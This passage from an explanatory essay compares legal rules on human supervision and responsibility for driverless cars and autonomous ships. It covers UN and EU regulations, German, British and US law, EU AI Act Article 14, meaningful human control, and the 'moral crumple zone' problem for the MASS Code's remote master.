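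Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, have its safety management audited, monitor the vehicles after sale and fit a recorder for safety data. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard is stricter than the one in Waymo's crash comparisons, where the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

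The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. A manufacturer can therefore get approval for a vehicle that no passenger could drive. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the rules don't cover assisted driving. A Level 2 driver is therefore as responsible as before.

Countries adopted identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a country accepts vehicles that another member has approved. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. An official told AFP, in a story carried by The Korea Herald, that the rules should enter into force in January 2027, while WAM gave a date about a month after the vote. January fits the usual waiting period of roughly six months under the 1958 agreement.

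### Who has to watch a driverless car?

National or state traffic law mostly determines who must supervise a car on the road and whether it may drive there. Vehicle approval doesn't settle either question.

The European Union's 2022 type-approval rules provide for a "remote intervention operator" only where the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. This person can help the vehicle from a distance but may not drive it.

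Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is stricter. It requires each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who must be a person rather than a company. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the road. The vehicle must signal when it needs a decision, and the supervisor then approves a manoeuvre or switches the driving function off. To guard against the supervisor's mistakes, the vehicle must refuse an approved manoeuvre that would endanger someone and enter its fallback state. Remote driving comes under a separate German ordinance, in force since December 2025, which requires the remote driver to pay attention throughout.

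Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is controlling it or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. The MASS Code, by contrast, calls for somebody to be ready to take over every autonomous function. The same software with the same attentive supervisor could therefore count as autonomous on a ship but not on a British road.

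The British Act distinguishes between journeys with and without a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who may have to take over. That person generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but becomes responsible again once they have been asked to take over and have had enough time to respond. On a journey without such a user, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The government plans to introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

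In the United States, federal law mainly regulates the vehicle and leaves regulation of drivers to the states. It has no general requirement for a remote supervisor, which is one reason Senator Markey wants federal standards for remote staff. California requires companies to maintain a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator. Since July 2026, state law has also required them to staff an emergency telephone line and let first responders beside the car speak to a remote person. When an emergency official sends a message to avoid an area, the company must direct its cars away from it within two minutes.

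| Rules for vehicles with no driver on board | Must a person watch? | Must a person be reachable? | Who mainly answers for the driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code (voluntary) | Yes, on board or ashore | Yes | The master |
| UN regulation | No | Depends on the design | The manufacturer, for the vehicle's safety |
| EU type-approval | No | Only if the safety concept includes a remote operator | The manufacturer, for the vehicle's safety |
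| Germany | No | Yes, the technical supervisor | The vehicle's owner, and the supervisor for their own mistakes |
| United Kingdom | No | The licensed operator must respond to problems | The authorised entity and the licensed operator |
| US federal law | No general rule | No general rule | Left mostly to the states |
| California | No | Yes | The company with the permit |

In January 2026, a remote agent in Michigan gave a Waymo car a wrong answer in an incident involving a school bus in Austin. Who answers for such a mistake depends on which law applies. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the operator for traffic offences, so the company would get the ticket, not the agent. In Germany, the agent might be the technical supervisor and could be personally at fault, although the vehicle's owner must insure them. In Britain, the regulator could act against the companies. If an operator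 ashore made a similar mistake with a ship, the Code would still make the master responsible for the ship.

A country whose law doesn't require a human watcher may have moved the duty of supervision from a person to an organisation. Unlike an individual supervisor, an organisation can hire enough staff, change the software or stop the fleet. But it can also spread a decision across so many people that none of them feels responsible for it, which is a reason to name a responsible person, as Germany does.

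### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight of cars and ships?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act resembles paragraph 8.7. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard its output or stop it.

But Article 14 doesn't apply directly to self-driving cars. The Act largely exempts products covered by certain older EU laws, including those on motor vehicles and marine equipment. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. A robotaxi company therefore can't break Article 14 by having nobody watch its cars, though the article could influence a future type-approval rule.

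The answer is nearly the same for ships. If an autonomous navigation system counts as marine equipment under EU law, the exemption applies. If it doesn't count, it probably isn't a high-risk system, because the Act's separate list of high-risk uses doesn't include navigating a ship. That list does include safety components used to manage road traffic. Software that controls a city's traffic lights may therefore need human oversight under Article 14 once the duties for high-risk systems apply, even though driverless cars won't.

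### Meaningful human control

A law can name a responsible person without giving that person any control. Philosophers and campaigners use the term "meaningful human control" for control that would make the responsibility fair. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it an influential definition with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

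The first condition, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. For example, people have a strong reason to keep a ship away from divers. A ship tracks that reason if it turns away when a boat raises a diver's flag, but not if it holds its course because its planner has no penalty for going near divers.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system understands what it can do and how it may affect others, and recognises that others could rightly hold them responsible. Mukherjee and colleagues summarise tracing more loosely, as being able to trace an outcome to at least one person involved in design, deployment or operation. The requirement to understand the system matters because without it, a company could satisfy the condition by putting anyone's name on a form.

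Neither condition requires a person to watch the machine or approve its actions. A driverless car could meet both if it responded properly to children near a school bus and its engineers understood how it would behave. A supervisor who approves every action could fail the second condition if they did not understand what they were approving.

The Waymo software release that made cars pass school buses is a harder case. Tracking failed because the cars moved off when nearby children were a good reason to stay. It is less clear whether tracing failed, because Waymo's engineers understood their software in general but did not identify this effect of an August change until October. If tracing requires someone to have foreseen the particular failure, few complex systems will meet it. A more workable version would require that someone understood the risk of such side effects and had a duty to look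 for them.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite lacking control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

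One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. Many accounts still put most of the blame on the operators. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they also had little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

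Long before automation, a ship's master could be punished for an accident he didn't start. In December 2007 a drifting crane barge hit the tanker *Hebei Spirit*, anchored off South Korea, and thousands of tonnes of oil escaped. The master hadn't caused the barge to break loose, but he was responsible for the tanker. A court jailed him and his chief officer a year later, and South Korea's Supreme Court afterwards overturned the prison sentences.

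On the road, the person nearest to a failure is usually the driver of a Level 2 car. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the law encourages people to blame these drivers even for crashes they had little chance of preventing. They add that misleading marketing can lead drivers to trust a system beyond its limits, and that drivers may then have to answer for the result.

Courts sometimes divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025 a Miami jury found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash. The driver had been using Tesla's Autopilot and reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla contested the verdict. Dividing responsibility makes sense when both a person and a design contributed to a crash.

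The nearest person can still be at fault under Elish's idea. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment, but investigators thought that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A useful test is whether a competent person with the same information and time would have prevented the harm. If so, some blame is fair; otherwise, the person is serving as a crumple zone, regardless of their job description.

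### Is human control possible on a highly autonomous ship?

Albrecht and colleagues doubt that naming a human controller can close what philosophers call the "responsibility gap" for the most autonomous ships. The gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm and blaming someone seems appropriate, but nobody had enough control to deserve blame. They consider meaningful human control the only solution so far, because it keeps a person close enough to the machine's decisions to be responsible for them.

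They then argue that this solution often fails. It requires a person who is significantly involved in the decisions and has the expertise to judge them. Someone who approves each decision under time pressure may just be rubber-stamping it. Experts can fail too, because people tend to give a computer's recommendation too much weight even when their own judgement is better.

Poor communication makes it even harder for operators to take part in a vehicle's decisions, and impossible when they can't reach it. Bandwidth at sea is often limited, and radio hardly works underwater, where the alternatives are a cable of limited length or slow acoustic signals.

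Albrecht and colleagues' main objection would remain even with a perfect link. Owners use highly autonomous systems to gain speed and to keep people out of dangerous work, and they lose much of that benefit if a person has to be involved in every important decision. If the person approves decisions quickly enough to keep the benefit, the control is no longer meaningful. They conclude that meaningful human control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy. Where responsibility is essential, as with weapons, they would use AI only to support human decisions. Elsewhere they would accept other safeguards, such as extensive testing, if the risk is demonstrably low.

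This conclusion depends on a narrow definition of control. Albrecht and colleagues require a person to be involved in the system's important decisions, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow responsibility to lie with a designer who understood the system. By their broader definition, a ship could choose its own manoeuvres and still be under meaningful human control. The narrower definition suits a weapon that selects a target more than it suits a cargo ship that adjusts its course by a few degrees.

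Human control also conflicts less with performance on ships than in cars, because a ship can often wait a few minutes for an officer's approval without losing speed. The conflict is greatest for underwater vehicles and for ships in crowded water, where time or communication is limited.

Human control is also probably not the only way to close a responsibility gap, because a legislature can decide in advance who will answer for a failure. The British Act, for example, makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. This doesn't prove that anyone at the company is morally to blame, but it gives victims someone to claim against and the company a reason to prevent the next accident. Those are two of the main reasons for wanting someone to be responsible.

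### Could the Code's master do the job?

A master can be responsible for a ship at all times without always being awake. On an ordinary ship, the master sleeps while a qualified officer keeps watch under the master's orders and knows when to call. The master answers for those orders and for responding when called. A master ashore could do the same with trained watchkeepers, so the Code's basic idea is plausible.

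Some of the wording still can't be met literally. Operators can't "always" be able to take over, because links fail, which is why the Code also has rules on fallback states. No takeover can be free of risk to the task, either. Under the Code, the master should also receive alerts at all times, yet crewing levels should allow enough rest, and STCW generally requires at least ten hours of rest in any 24. One master can't stay available for alerts and get that rest for long, so a remote centre would need several masters to take turns.

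When masters take turns in command, each new master becomes responsible for a situation that developed under somebody else. Three masters working eight-hour shifts would hand over command 29 times on a ten-day voyage. The *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for about 33 hours before running aground, which would have spanned parts of at least five such shifts. The last master would have been responsible when the ship hit the shoal, though the first might have had the best chance of noticing that the satellite signal had gone.

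The master may also have too little time to act. If a boat one nautical mile away turns towards the ship and the gap closes at 20 knots, they will meet in three minutes. A master who took 2.9 minutes to take over, the emergency average in Wróbel's survey, would have about six seconds left. A master already at a console would have more time, but only if they were watching that ship.

The Code allows one master per ship at a time, but Chapter 14 doesn't prevent one person from being master of several ships. As with remote operators, each added ship makes it more likely that two will need the master at once. If both situations are urgent, the master can't give each one "ample time", however skilled they are.

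A master supervising one ship in open water, with a good link and an early warning, could probably meet the duties in paragraph 8.7. In a crowded strait, a master supervising several ships, or relying on a system that hides its mistakes, could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The Code recommends that software be traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it, which spreads accountability more widely. But it names no comparable individual at those companies, and the master will be the easiest person to identify after an accident.

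A mandatory code could reduce this risk by making the master's responsibility depend on real control. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a similar proposal for cars by the legal scholars Omri Rachum-Twaig and Ohad Perl. A human supervisor's liability would depend on whether the automated system had given adequate alerts and information about the road and the system's own condition. Applied at sea, the same rule would make the master responsible for a failure that followed a timely, accurate warning, and the company responsible if the warning was late, wrong or missing.

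Investigators would need evidence to apply such a rule, and the Code already provides for some. Ships should keep, for at least 30 days, logs detailed enough to reconstruct remote commands and automated decisions. Investigators could use these to establish when the system detected a danger, when it alerted the master and what was on the master's screen. The same figures could be collected from ordinary voyages during the experience-building phase, including how long masters took to respond and how much time they had left. Regulators could then replace "ample time" with a number for each type of ship and stretch of water before the duty becomes binding.
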